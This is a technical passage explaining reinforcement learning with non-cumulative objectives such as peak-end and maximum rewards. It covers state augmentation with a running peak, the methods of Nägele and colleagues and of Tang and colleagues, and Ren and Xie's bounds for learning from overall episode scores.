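In the first row, the state includes a clock, so the fitted reward reproduces the evaluator's scores exactly. If the evaluator's rule is right, this reward is correct. A robot trained on the true step rewards would choose 5, 0, 0 and lose 3.5 points on the evaluator's score.

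In the second row, the fitted reward gives +1 for every step of mild pain. The peak-end score is −6 whether there is one such step or ten, so the extra nine do no harm by the evaluator's standard, though they do great harm if pain is summed over steps.

The third choice is bad under both standards. The standard method fits a sum even when the evaluator judges by peaks, so treating the evaluator's rule as the true objective doesn't make the method safe. A robot that is supposed to maximise a peak needs a different training objective.

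### Adding the peak to the state

The best action for a peak-end objective can depend on what has already happened. Suppose the cup robot has three steps. Half the time the cup starts on a crowded counter, where lifting it out without touching anything is worth 6. Otherwise the counter is empty and the lift is worth 0. Either way, the lift leaves the robot in the same state, holding the cup in the middle of the room. It can then carry the cup steadily and set it down neatly, with each step worth 2, or it can make one quick, graceful movement worth 5 and set the cup down clumsily, which is worth 0.

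| Value of the lift | Score if steady (2, 2) | Score if quick (5, 0) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | (6 + 2)/2 = 4 | (6 + 0)/2 = 3 | steady |
| 0 | (2 + 2)/2 = 2 | (5 + 0)/2 = 2.5 | quick |

The robot should protect the ending after an impressive lift, because it already has its peak, and try for a peak after an ordinary one. This policy averages 3.25, compared with 3 for always being steady and 2.75 for always being quick.

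The robot can't learn to do this from any step reward defined on the original state. Under any such reward, the steady option earns the same total after either lift, and so does the quick option. So either the same option scores higher both times, or the two tie and the reward favors neither. Adding a clock to the state doesn't help, because the time is the same in both cases. The problem arises because the starting counter varies. If the robot always started at the crowded counter, a step reward for following the best path would work.

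The solution is to add the best step reward so far, m, to the state. After each step, the software replaces m with the larger of m and the latest reward. The robot receives nothing until the last step, which pays

½ · max(m, r_H) + ½ · r_H.

This payment depends only on the enlarged state and the action, so the task is an ordinary decision problem. Standard algorithms can compare 4 with 3 when m = 6, and 2 with 2.5 when m = 0. If bad moments can also be peaks, m stores the most extreme reward, including its sign.

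The drawback is a larger state space. With 100 original states and ten possible step rewards, the robot may have to learn what to do in 1,000 combinations of state and reward.

Peaks are also sensitive to errors in learned step rewards. Suppose ten steps are equally good, and the estimate for each has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation 1. The expected error in their sum is 0, but the expected error in their peak is 1.54, because the largest estimate tends to belong to an overrated step.

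### General methods

*Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives Using Reinforcement Learning* (Nägele, Olle et al., 2024) extends this idea to any function f of the step rewards. At each step, the method gives the robot a new reward equal to the change in its score, so the new rewards add up to the final score. It also keeps track of the information about past step rewards needed to calculate the new reward. For a maximum, this is the best step reward so far; for a mean, the running total and the number of steps; and for the peak-end rule, the best step reward so far and the latest one.

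Every policy provably has the same expected score in the original problem and the converted one, so standard algorithms keep their guarantees even when outcomes are random. Storing the whole history in the state always works, but the state then grows with every step. Under certain conditions, storing a fixed number of values is enough.

In their smallest example, the agent aims to maximise the expected reward of its worst step. The first step is equally likely to give 1 or −1. The agent then chooses between a certain 0 and a gamble with a 90% chance of 1 and a 10% chance of −2. The best policy is to gamble after a 1 and take the 0 after a −1, which scores −0.15 on average. An earlier algorithm that keeps no record of past rewards always takes the 0 and scores −0.5, which is worse than the −0.2 from always gambling.

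The conversion also helped in larger tasks. In a spacecraft-landing game, Nägele and colleagues penalised the highest speed reached during a flight. This gave a better trade-off between speed and the other goals than penalising the squared speed at every step. In a task of simplifying diagrams of quantum processes, an agent rewarded for the best diagram it found along the way reached the best performance in about half as many training steps as one rewarded for the final diagram. Learning started slowly in some tasks with many hundreds of steps, possibly because an untrained agent rarely improves on its starting point and so receives almost no reward.

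Tang and colleagues leave the state and the step rewards unchanged and work backwards from the end. Their method, *recursive reward aggregation*, keeps a summary of the rewards still to come from each state. It needs a starting value for the summary, a rule for updating it with one more reward, and a function that turns it into a score. For a maximum, the update is

m_t = max(r_t, m_{t+1}).

The method generalises the Bellman equation, which calculates a state's value from the next reward and the next state's value. It also covers means, variances and ranges, but not medians, because no fixed-size summary is enough to calculate them exactly.

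The peak-end rule fits this format, with the best remaining reward and the last reward as the summary. But working backwards can choose the wrong action. From the middle of the room, the quick option scores 2.5 and the steady one 2, so the backward calculation keeps the quick option. But if the lift was worth 6, the steady option was better, by 4 to 3. The same reversal violated the third axiom. Tang and colleagues' optimality theorem concerns a policy that is at least as good as every other from every state, and no such policy exists here.

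A maximum causes no such reversal when outcomes are certain. If outcomes are random, though, the expected maximum generally differs from the maximum of the expected rewards. Tang and colleagues suggest learning the whole distribution of scores if the goal is the expected maximum, and leave a full analysis to future work.

Their experiments show how much the choice of rule can affect behaviour. In a version of the landing game, an agent trained on the discounted maximum used its engines aggressively and was more likely to land hard or lose control, while one trained on the worst step descended cautiously. An agent trained on the sum minus the variance stayed in the air until the mission ended, because both good and bad landings produce extreme rewards. Someone might endorse a rule in the abstract but not the behaviour it leads to.

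Both groups also trained agents to invest in shares, using the Sharpe ratio (the average return divided by its standard deviation). In Nägele and colleagues' test, optimising the exact ratio did better than optimising an older approximation in the training years (13.3 against 10.5) but not in later years (0.51 against 0.53). Tang and colleagues report a ratio of 1.12 in later years for their method and 0.48 for the conversion method. With five runs each and standard deviations of 0.92 and 0.79, this difference could be due to chance.

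### Learning a policy from overall scores alone

These methods assume that the software has access to every step reward during training, but an evaluator may give only an overall judgement. Ren and Xie study this case for recorded episodes with noisy numerical scores. They assume that the learner is given the rule and that the goal is to maximise the expected score.

This can be very hard under their all-success rule when each step has two possible actions and the recorded actions are random. For any two candidates for the correct sequence, the data look the same under both, with a score of 0 every time, unless one of the n recorded episodes exactly matches a candidate. The probability of such a match is at most n · 2^(1−H).

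A policy that favours the wrong action at even one step succeeds at most half the time. Ren and Xie combine these two facts to prove the lower bound on the loss given earlier. Getting the loss below 1/8 can take more than 2^(H−2) episodes, or about 268 million for 30 steps. The data cover each individual step well, since the correct action appears about half the time, but they lack complete successful episodes.

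The same bound applies to an evaluator who judges by the worst moment, but not to one who judges by the best. Under the best-moment rule, random actions score 1 unless every step fails, which happens in only one of the 2^H possible episodes.

Ren and Xie also give conditions under which the number of episodes needed grows only polynomially with H. The rule must combine the current step reward u with the score v of the rest of the episode as

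a(u) · v + b(u),

where a(u) lies between 0 and 1, and neither a nor b changes more than L times as fast as u. The sum has this form, with a(u) = 1 and b(u) = u. The all-success rule has it too, with a(u) = u and b(u) = 0. The theorem also requires that the candidate rewards include the true one, that the candidate value functions can represent the needed values closely, and that some step reward could account for each candidate value.

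Two coefficients then determine the difficulty. The reward-process coefficient κ measures how well overall scores distinguish candidate step rewards. The second, the *Bellman inverse coefficient* χ, measures how well those differences survive when the algorithm plans backwards. Write T_t for the value the algorithm calculates at step t from reward r_t and its current estimate of the rest, and T′_t for the same calculation with r′_t. Then χ is the largest value, over all policies, estimates and pairs of rewards, of

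[E(r_1 − r′_1)² + … + E(r_H − r′_H)²] / [E(T_1 − T′_1)² + … + E(T_H − T′_H)²].

For the sum, χ = 1, because the estimate for the other steps cancels out. Under the all-success rule, a difference at one step is multiplied by the probability of completing the other steps. If that probability is always at least 10%, χ is at most 100. But χ can be very large in long tasks. If a robot gets each step right half the time, its chance of completing the other 19 steps of a 20-step task is about one in 500,000.

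Apart from constants, logarithmic factors and errors from imperfect models or unfinished training, the loss in expected score is at most

V² · L · [√(κ · H² · C / n) + √(χ · H⁴ / n)],

where V is the largest possible score and C measures how well the data cover the best policy. If κ, χ and the other factors grow only polynomially with H, so does the number of episodes needed. The all-success rule has the right form, but both coefficients can grow exponentially, and the bound is then too weak to be useful.

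The maximum doesn't have the right form, because max(u, v) is not a multiple of v plus a constant. This matters when outcomes are random. Suppose the current step is worth 3 and the best later step will be worth 5 or 0 with equal probability. The expected peak is 4. An algorithm that uses only the expected value of the best later step, 2.5, would calculate max(3, 2.5) = 3.

Adding the running peak to the state would fix the calculation if the learner had access to the step rewards. Here it doesn't, so it would have to infer that peak from the same overall scores.

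Ren and Xie's second objection to the maximum is that κ can be infinite, as in the earlier example where every recorded episode scores 1. But if the peak really is the goal, every policy that stays within the recorded behaviour also scores 1, so the missing information isn't needed to choose among them.
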